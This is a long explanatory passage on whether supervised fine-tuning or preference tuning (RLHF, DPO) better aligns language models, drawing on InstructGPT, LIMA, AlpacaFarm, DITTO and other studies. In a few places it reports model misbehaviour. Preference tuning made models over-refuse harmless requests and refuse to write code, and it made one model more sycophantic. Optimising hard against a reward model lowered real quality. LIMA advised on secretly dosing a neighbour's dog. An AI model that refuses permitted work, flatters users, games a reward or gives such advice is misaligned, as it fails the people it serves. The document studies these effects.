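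This is probably because repeated training makes a model more confident in particular wordings. Suppose it gives "cycling" a probability of 90% and "biking" 2%. A held-out demonstration that uses "biking" then adds 3.9 to the loss, even though the model's own summary is good. The finding supports the complaint that likelihood is a poor measure of quality, but it also shows that SFT can keep improving a model by people's standards while validation loss rises. Developers who stop at the lowest validation loss may be comparing RLHF with a weaker SFT model than they could have trained. Ouyang and colleagues avoided that mistake, which makes their 73% more convincing.

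### Where SFT did better

The raters' overall preference hid some differences that went the other way. OpenAI's post gives these results, which combine the three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents information that is not in the supplied text (lower is better) | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
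| Score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The first row covers tasks such as summarising a supplied article, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT invented information about twice as often as the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues' paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21%, which makes the gap wider. The objection that RLHF made hallucination worse is based on these figures.

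The SFT model may have made things up less often partly because its answers contained less information. Half of the demonstrations for contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. In one version of TruthfulQA, with instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest SFT model's answers were true 85% of the time but both true and informative only 21% of the time. A user who wants a reliable summary might still prefer the SFT model, but a single overall ranking doesn't weight that user's priorities separately.

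InstructGPT's lead on TruthfulQA also calls for some caution. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the test's automatic scoring overstated the gains from RLHF, and human evaluators found only small improvements over GPT-3.

RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tasks. On French-to-English translation, with examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 39.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The SFT model scored 35.1 and the plain RLHF model 26.6. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, which raised the score to 36.8. They used that mixture for the models they called InstructGPT, and raters liked those models' outputs about as much as the plain RLHF models'.

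### A yardstick that matches the training

Both projects measured success mainly by asking raters which output they preferred. That test is much closer to what RLHF optimises than to what SFT optimises.

On Reddit posts, however, Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models scored slightly lower than their SFT models on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The researchers regard this as a weakness of ROUGE, and they are probably right, since nobody wants a summary for its overlap with another summary. But their evidence is that ROUGE agrees poorly with raters, which assumes that the raters' judgement is the right standard.

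The evaluation wasn't fully circular, because the final judges were people, not the reward model, and they could catch its mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues trained harder against an earlier reward model, raters came to like the summaries less even as the predicted preference kept rising. The ratings of coverage and accuracy add some detail about why people preferred the RLHF summaries. In the InstructGPT project, RLHF won even though the raters were told to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

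But the people who judged the outputs in both projects were not the people who needed them. If contractors tend to overlook an error or favor a certain style, the reward model will learn that tendency, which will also raise the model's win rate in the test. The results are therefore good evidence that RLHF satisfies people who judge outputs in this way, but weaker evidence that it gives users what they want.

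### The missing equal-data baseline

The other gap is in how much human work each method received. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison required spending a similar amount of their raters' time on writing high-quality demonstrations, which they couldn't afford. Their SFT models were trained on summaries written by Reddit users. Their RLHF models started from the same summaries and were then trained using thousands of hours of judgements from trained and supervised contractors. They were also trained on a larger pool of posts, about 288,000 before the researchers set some aside for testing, because reinforcement learning doesn't need human-written summaries. The models that scored 61% and 43% therefore differed in the amount and quality of human work behind them as well as in the training method.

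In the InstructGPT project, the same team wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation. But RLHF used much more human data than SFT. The contractors wrote about 12,700 demonstrations for training. For RLHF, they also ranked at least four outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, or more than 130,000 outputs. Training the largest RLHF model also took about 12 times as much computation as training the largest SFT model.

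The prompts differed as well:

| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote all the prompts in the main test. The SFT model had trained on only 1,430 customer prompts, while the RLHF model had trained on more than 31,000, using a reward model trained on nearly 27,000. Many of the contractors' prompts were also near-duplicates, which the researchers had made by combining one instruction with different sets of examples. Some of InstructGPT's 73% win rate over SFT could come from this additional training on customers' prompts, which more demonstrations for such prompts would also have provided. To find out, the researchers would have had to have the contractors spend their ranking hours writing demonstrations for customers' prompts,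 and then train an SFT model on those demonstrations.

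## Does the advantage remain when both methods get the same annotation budget?

Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have their contractors spend as much time writing demonstrations as they spent comparing summaries. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested equal budgets more cheaply by using mostly public datasets and counting every label as if a developer still had to buy it. The paper compared different ways of dividing a fixed number of labels between demonstrations and comparisons.

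### Splitting one budget

They did this for four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering general requests helpfully, following instructions that a program can check (such as a word limit), and solving grade-school maths problems. The budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget for SFT and the rest for preference tuning. For example, a budget of 10,000 with a 25% SFT share meant training on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 comparisons.

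Every run started from a pretrained model with no further training, usually Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers repeated the tests on smaller models from both families, totaling more than 1,000 training runs. They used DPO for the comparisons and checked the results with KTO, a similar method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. Within each task, either both kinds of data came from people or both came from models. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers against reference answers, and the other two tasks were marked automatically.

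Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. Above that, the best share of comparisons grew with the budget, often reaching three for every demonstration. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% SFT share.

In that last result, the smaller budget covered 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, and the larger one covered 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. The larger run had more of both but did no better. The result therefore reflects how soon demonstrations for a single task stop helping at least as much as it reflects how good comparisons are.

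Matching the number of examples also doesn't make them equal in quality. For summarisation, the researchers reused data from OpenAI's project, in which Reddit users wrote the demonstrations but trained contractors made the comparisons. For maths, they generated both kinds of label with GPT-4o, and even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone. Maths differs from summarisation in other ways too, but this result is a reason not to attribute the whole gain on the other tasks to comparisons themselves.

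### The cold-start problem

Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked badly. When the researchers applied DPO directly to pretrained models, the smaller ones improved little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at maths. SFT kept improving models of every size as the data grew. This failure of preference tuning without SFT is known as the cold-start problem.

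Raghavendra and colleagues held the budget at 10,000 examples and used 10%, 1% or none of it for SFT demonstrations. They report that an SFT share of under 10% can raise results on GSM8K, a maths test, by 15 to 20%. The improvement on instruction following was more gradual.

To see what had changed, they read 50 of the maths answers by hand. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step in a set format. After DPO alone, it showed its working more often, but it didn't keep to the format and was hardly more accurate. When it was trained on 1,000 demonstrations before DPO, it did both much better.

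They attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, which in this case was a pretrained model that seldom wrote out its steps. Lowering β, which sets the strength of that penalty, helped slightly, as we would expect if they are right. There may also be a simpler reason. If both answers in a comparison show their working in the right format, the rater's choice between them provides no information about the format, whereas a single demonstration does.

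Demonstrations seem to be a cheap way to show a model what kind of answer people want, and comparisons a better way to refine it. Jeon and colleagues' earlier simulations also suggested this. However, the difficulty of training without demonstrations first may be specific to methods that use stored pairs of answers. Raghavendra and colleagues note that some recent reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

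### When labels cost different amounts

So far a demonstration and a comparison have counted as one example each, but they rarely cost the same. When the researchers generated their maths data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human annotation, they cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They therefore put the price ratio of demonstrations to comparisons between 1:1 and 2:1.

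The human estimate for demonstrations is probably too low for the kind of data InstructGPT needed. It comes from Dynabench, where people write short items to test models, and a careful answer to an open-ended request takes longer to write.

The researchers then replotted their results for Llama 3.1 8B on maths and instruction following, assuming that a demonstration cost 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, it was still better to do some initial SFT and spend most of the money on comparisons. SFT kept its advantage only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. The second condition can occur in practice, since the Reddit summaries had cost OpenAI nothing.

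### A flatter picture in 2026

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same tasks and splits. They added the newer Qwen 3 models, a 14-billion-parameter model, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new outputs from the model being trained. They asked which splits came close to the best one, rather than only which split was best.

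On most tasks, the splits that kept at least 90% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the range from no SFT to all SFT. With more than 5,000 examples, the curves for different splits converged. With fewer, the results were noisy and the ranking of the splits changed from budget to budget. This makes the threshold of 1,000 examples look approximate, although Wang and colleagues accept that very small budgets favour SFT.

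Keeping 90% of the best score is a loose standard, since a model that scores 72% would pass if the best one scored 80%. The choice of split mattered more at 95%. An even split met that standard in only 20% of cases for Llama models on helpfulness and 40% on instruction following.

The choice of measure may also have made the difference between the methods look smaller. Raghavendra and colleagues judged summaries by GPT-4o's preferences, whereas Wang and colleagues used ROUGE, which gives higher scores to models that imitate human-written summaries.

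Which method does better can also depend on model size. In another controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), SFT beat DPO by 5.3 percentage points on GSM8K with 1.5-billion-parameter models. At 7 billion parameters, SFT barely changed the model's score, while SimPO, a variant of DPO that had done worst at the smaller size, did best with 85.8%. On a harder maths test and on general benchmarks, all the methods scored within about half a point of each other. A result from one task and one model size is therefore weak evidence about which method is better overall.

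### AlpacaFarm and its human judges

In *AlpacaFarm*, an older Stanford project, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model with RLHF on human comparisons and had people judge the final outputs. The two budget studies did neither. The Stanford researchers mainly wanted to replace expensive raters with simulated ones, built by prompting OpenAI's models, but they also ran the experiments with real people to check the simulation.

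AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations. It then sampled pairs of outputs from the fine-tuned model for another 10,000 prompts and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to choose the better output in each pair. It used different methods to train models on these choices, and people compared the models' outputs with those of OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 test instructions.

| Method | Human-judged win rate against Davinci003 |
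|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| Further SFT on the preferred output of each pair | 37.9% |
| Further SFT on best-of-n winners | 45.7% |
| Best-of-n with 1,024 samples | 50.7% |
| RLHF with PPO | 55.1% |

Most of the rise from 6.5% to 55.1% came from the first 10,000 demonstrations. Training on another 42,000 slightly lowered the score from human judges and slightly raised the score from simulated ones. Using 10,000 comparisons for RLHF added almost 11 points. This pattern fits the later budget experiments well.

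The design favoured RLHF, though. The demonstrations came from the earlier Alpaca project, which had generated them with Davinci003, and the trained models were then compared with Davinci003 itself. A perfect imitator would therefore win only half of its comparisons, however many demonstrations it saw. Higher-quality demonstrations written by humans might have produced a better supervised model.

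The other is length. The SFT model's outputs averaged 278 characters. Best-of-n with 16 samples raised the average to 570, and PPO's outputs were longer still. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers and simulated raters both preferred longer outputs, but did not report win rates for outputs of equal length, so some of the 11 points may reflect that preference.

### Imitating the winners or learning from both answers

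When the budget experiments switched from demonstrations to comparisons, they also changed the training objective. Researchers can separate the two effects by training two models on the same comparisons, one that imitates only the preferred answers and one that also learns from the rejected answers.

In AlpacaFarm, training the model to imitate the preferred outputs lowered its win rate with human judges from 44.3% to 37.9%. With simulated judges, the win rate barely changed (36.7% before and 36.6% after), but DPO, trained on simulated comparisons, reached 46.8%. So training only on the preferred outputs lost most of the value of the comparisons. This may be partly because those outputs came from the SFT model itself, sampled more randomly than in the final test, and were often not very good.

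In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, in which both answers in each pair came from models weaker than the one being trained. They removed stronger models' answers from a public preference dataset and trained two Llama models on the rest. They averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

| Further training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
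| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the full pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the models' quality towards that of the weaker answers. DPO improved the models slightly, because the difference between a poor answer and a worse one was still a useful training signal.

The effect is clearer in a toy version of the experiment. Llama 3.2 3B initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81, turning almost every word into a heading, when the preferred answer in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two. When Geng and colleagues reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed.

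Learning from comparisons can take a model beyond its examples, but it can also take it far beyond what people want. People who prefer three headings to two don't want 81. A comparison shows which direction to move in but not where to stop, while a demonstration with three headings at least suggests that three is about right.

DPO's loss may make this overshooting more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss responds more strongly to the rejected answer than to the preferred one. Suppose a model gives both answers a probability of 10%. Raising the preferred answer to 15% multiplies the ratio of preferred to rejected by 1.5, but lowering the rejected answer to 5% doubles it. Training can even lower the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which no rater has seen.

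*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) disputes that the rejected answers matter so much. It argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that a wide gap between the two answers helps mainly because it tends to come with a better preferred answer. The disagreement is partly about degree, since Geng and colleagues also found that the preferred answers must not be much worse than the model's own, and that the size of the gap matters most once that condition is met. Their gains in the table are about one point or less.

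Whether the advantage remains depends largely on how the demonstrations compare with what the model can already do. In the headings experiment, SFT on answers with nine headings raised the number of headings in the model's answers. Imitation works when the examples are better than the model's own answers, and rejected answers become more useful as better examples run out.

### What preference tuning adds in open recipes

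Most companies don't publish how each stage of training changes their models, but several open projects do. Many of them follow *Tülu 3* (2024), which used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks, for example, whether a maths answer is correct.

The preference data behind Tülu 3 involved little human judgement. Strong models wrote answers to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a model with 3 billion parameters with answers from one with 1.5 billion, and always treated the larger model's answer as better. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks. Improvements of this kind are good evidence for the training objective, but they can't show that comparisons capture human preferences, because no person judged the pairs.

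The choice of preference pairs still matters. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), researchers trained a small SFT model, OLMo 2 1B, on different preference datasets. Tülu 3's pairs raised its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 38.1 to 43.6, and its score on TruthfulQA from 42.1 to 44.4. A dataset of preferences about code left the ARC-Challenge score almost unchanged and slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score.

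*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later open model, reports that further SFT on reasoning written by a strong Qwen model made its SFT model worse. The same kind of text was useful for DPO when paired with answers from a much weaker Qwen model. Among full-scale recipes, this is about the closest to a fair test, because more demonstrations were available and training on them didn't help.

The table shows scores immediately before and after DPO for Olmo 3 and for Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Unlike Olmo 3, Apertus had already been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards before DPO.

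| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests, judged by a model) | 69.1 → 78.6 | 25.9 → 59.4 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 83.9 → 80.6 | 90.8 → 89.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 → 95.9 | 45.8 → 52.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 → 85.2 | 72.0 → 77.2 |
| BigBench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 88.8 → 89.1 | 75.2 → 66.7 |

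The gains are largest where a judge compares whole answers, but precise instruction following gets slightly worse in both models. Later reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's IFEval score to 89.0, well above its score after SFT, while its AlpacaEval score slipped to 74.2.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Amazon's model of the same name. The developers put the preference stage last of eight because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit. This stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, another test with a model as judge, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The developers call the stage RLHF, although they collected no new human judgements for it.

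Apertus's jump on AlpacaEval may again partly reflect longer answers, since its answers on chat benchmarks averaged 253 tokens before DPO and 495 after it. DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average by 5.9 points on the benchmarks that guided development but by only 0.7 on six that the developers had set aside. None of those six involves open-ended conversation, so they may not measure what DPO changed most.

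These recipes also had some drawbacks. During the preference stages, both Apertus models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

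## How far can a small set of good examples go?

SFT did best in the budget experiments when labels were scarce, even though nobody had selected the demonstrations carefully. Supporters of SFT argue that careful selection makes a small set much more effective.

### A thousand curated answers

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of demonstrations should be enough.

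The researchers tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from websites, mainly highly rated answers on Stack Exchange and how-to articles on wikiHow. They wrote another 200 themselves in a consistent, helpful tone, and adapted 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The resulting model, LIMA, had no training on comparisons.

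Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no significant difference, 65% of the time against OpenAI's Davinci003, which was trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the researchers trained on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations.

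These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 still won outright 57% of the time. The result against Davinci003 is also weak evidence about SFT and RLHF, because the two models had different pretraining. A direct test would be to train LIMA further on comparisons and see whether it improved. The test prompts may also have helped LIMA. Members of the LIMA team wrote most of them, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the writers of the training and test prompts gave them some shared assumptions.

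LIMA is better evidence of how little data it takes to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's outputs. Filtering the answers for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of its conversational replies that the researchers considered excellent from 45% to 76%.

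A small dataset also leaves out many situations. Only 13 of the demonstrations the researchers wrote dealt with harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it did worse when the harmful intent was only implied. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

### What tuning changes

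Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis by comparing models' probabilities before and after tuning. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the pretrained version the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

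They did this for 1,000 questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF. The token the chat model produced was the pretrained model's top-ranked token 78% of the time and among its top three 92% of the time. The tokens that shifted most were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Two models tuned with SFT alone showed similarly few changes.

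Counting changed tokens can understate the difference, though. If a tuned model starts its answer with "I cannot" where the pretrained model would have started with "Here is", the tuned model refuses a request that the pretrained model would have complied with. The rest of the refusal may still count as unchanged, because the pretrained model is only continuing the tuned model's text.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without changing the pretrained model. Their method, URIAL, puts a set of instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total, before the user's question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the outputs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table shows the average scores.

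| Pretrained model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Three good examples in a prompt thus did about as well as Meta's RLHF on this test. The result held up less well on MT-Bench, which asks a follow-up after each opening question. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared URIAL with the official tuned version of nine pretrained models, and URIAL's average score was lower for all nine. On opening questions alone, URIAL scored higher for only two, Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own test.

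The gap was widest on follow-up questions. The pretrained GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on opening questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. One reason is that URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Adding them raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success also came from how Lin and colleagues generated text, always choosing the most probable token and penalising repetition. With those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on opening questions without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

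These results don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the official versions had also gone through SFT on far more data. Zhao and colleagues used the same small set of good demonstrations either in the prompt or for SFT. The two methods did almost equally well on opening questions, but SFT did clearly better on follow-ups.

### Style that passes for substance

The evidence for small datasets relies heavily on judges who compare whole answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such comparisons can be badly misleading. They fine-tuned several open models on ChatGPT's outputs, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

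The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10. Imitation also did not improve performance in coding or on a broad set of exam questions.

The models had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the pretrained model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. GPT-4 judged 57% of the pretrained model's answers to have an authoritative tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was entirely wrong.

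The choice of examples was part of the problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the larger LLaMA on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27. SFT can therefore improve accuracy on a particular kind of task, though training on a broad sample of good-looking answers may not.

LIMA's demonstrations have a similar weakness. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. They tested both on GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer using LIMA's instructions for judges.

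| Training data | Correct answers | GPT-4o's preference |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge, GPT-4o, almost always preferred the model that was usually wrong, although it favoured the more accurate model on questions that required combining several facts. A high win rate therefore isn't enough to show that 1,000 general examples have taught a model all it needs.

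Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors on these tasks largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with thousands more. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar division in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a little SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

These results count against the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. They don't settle how much a model learns after pretraining, partly because the superficial alignment hypothesis has no definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) restate the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task. The program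 can use the pretrained model without adding to its length, but any prompts, training data or new parameters it needs do count. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

On this definition, the hypothesis is that tuning needs to add only a little information to a pretrained model. That may well be true, but it doesn't favour SFT, because a developer could get that information from either demonstrations or comparisons.

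### Getting more out of a few demonstrations

A small set of examples has a clearer advantage when the aim is to suit one person. Someone who wants help with emails can supply a few that she has written, but is unlikely to rank thousands of drafts. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method for this situation called DITTO. It needs fewer than ten demonstrations and works as follows:

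1. Briefly fine-tune an existing assistant model on the person's demonstrations with SFT.
2. Have the model write several answers of its own to each of the same prompts.
3. Pair each demonstration with these answers, and label the demonstration as the better one every time.
4. Train the model on the pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

The method assumes that the person's own writing is closer to what they want than anything the model produces, so nobody looks at the model's answers. With seven demonstrations and ten samples for each per round, four rounds give 280 pairs without further human work.

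The researchers also keep the answers from earlier rounds. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current answer, and 20% compare one with an older answer. The remaining 10% compare a newer answer with an older one, and the researchers label the newer one as better on the assumption that the model is improving.

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on 20 authors, training on seven texts by each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like another text by the same author, one not used in training. The researchers then recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students. Each wrote four demonstration emails, often by heavily editing a GPT-4 draft. The participants later judged emails generated for two new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others.

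| Method | Emails and blog posts, 10 authors | News articles, 10 authors | User study, 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

DITTO beat SFT by an average of 11.7 percentage points across the 20 authors and by 13.3 points in the user study (12 in the paper's introduction). SFT's results also varied much more by author. On emails and blog posts, its win rate ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%.

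The user study is small, but it avoids a weakness of the InstructGPT experiments. The people who judged the outputs were the ones whose preferences the model was supposed to learn, so they didn't have to guess what someone else had meant. They also wrote their own prompts for GPT-4, but these worked worse than giving it their demonstrations (46.9% against 51.6%), apparently because some of what they wanted was easier to show than to describe.

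### Four demonstrations against 500 choices

The researchers also compared demonstrations with ordinary comparisons for a single user. One of them wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of outputs from the starting model, Mistral 7B Instruct. DPO with the 500 pairs performed far worse than DITTO with the four demonstrations. DPO did better when the pairs came from a version of the model first fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but it would still have needed more than 500 pairs to match DITTO.

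Shaikh and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are about ten times more sample-efficient than pairwise choices for learning what an individual wants. The difference is over a hundredfold if we only count examples, but writing an email takes longer than choosing between two. The evidence is thin because it comes from one member of the research team, who knew the experiment's purpose.

However, there is good reason to expect demonstrations to have some advantage. If every draft from the model opens with a stock phrase and sounds like a form letter, the user can only choose the less bad one. Many such choices may never show how she writes, whereas her first demonstration does. This problem is smaller for general helpfulness, because an assistant model already produces some answers that most people would like.

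DITTO's success also depended on earlier tuning. When Shaikh and colleagues ran SFT on a pretrained Mistral model instead of the assistant version, the resulting model won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO. They suspect that a handful of demonstrations can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to suit a particular person. So DITTO can adapt a model that already works as an assistant, but it hasn't been shown to replace the data used to build one.

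The adaptation also made some models refuse to write programs, with answers such as "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers avoided this by switching off the added parameters for requests unrelated to the user's writing.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

SFT and DITTO used the same demonstrations, so DITTO's gain can't have come from extra human judgement. The demonstrations contained some information about what people wanted that SFT didn't extract.

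DITTO differs in treating demonstrations as evidence about a reward. This idea, known as inverse reinforcement learning, is older than language models. The learner looks for a reward under which the person's behaviour scores higher than its own, trains to earn more of that reward, then repeats the process. Jiaxiang Li and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for language models in 2024, as did Sun and van der Schaar.

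For one prompt x, let d be the demonstration and m an answer sampled from the model. The loss is the Bradley–Terry one that developers use to fit a reward model to human comparisons, except that the demonstration wins automatically. With DPO's expression for the reward, the gap between the two scores is

β log [p(d | x) / q(d | x)] − β log [p(m | x) / q(m | x)]

At first, the model being trained (p) matches the reference model (q), so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the demonstration and halves that of the sampled answer. With β at 1, the gap becomes log 4, the predicted chance that the demonstration wins rises to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. Under SFT, only the increase in the demonstration's probability would directly affect the loss.

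This matters for habits the model already has. If a user's four emails never contain "I hope this message finds you well", SFT makes the phrase less likely only as a side effect of making her words more likely. In DITTO, the phrase keeps appearing in the rejected answers, so training reduces its probability directly. In a comparison of their emails, GPT-4 used this phrase and other clichés more often than DITTO did.

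In principle, reward learning can also make a model better than its demonstrator. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO will do this if the demonstrations fall far enough short of the best achievable reward and the trained model ends up close enough to the best possible model. That could be useful for writing clear explanations, but it is harder to say what it would mean for a model to be better than a person at sounding like that person.

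The approach assumes that the person's demonstration is better than the model's answer. Once the model writes as well as the person, the correct prediction is a tie, but the labels still mark every model answer as worse. The learned reward may then depend on anything that distinguishes the two, including the person's spelling mistakes. DITTO's results got worse after more than six rounds, which Shaikh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

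### Training on written principles

People can also describe what they want in general terms. Developers increasingly write a document, often called a constitution or model spec, that describes the values and character they intend for a model, and use other models to turn it into training data. Much of this training is supervised, but it can use far more text than LIMA's 1,000 examples.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, combined supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning. They wrote about ten statements for each of 11 characters, such as a sarcastic assistant or one devoted to human flourishing. A larger model generated the preferred answers with these statements in its prompt, and the model being trained generated the rejected answers without them. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on these pairs, the model generated descriptions of itself and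 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 12,000 of these texts.

To test how well the character lasted, they gave the trained model an answer from the original model, which had no special character, and asked it to "Tell me more". A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from the reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after the added SFT. The score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B.

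So supervised fine-tuning made the character more robust even after preference tuning. This doesn't show that it is the better method, because the experiment didn't test it alone and the extra stage also gave the models more data. The classifier also measured whether a reply sounded like the character, not whether it served the user.

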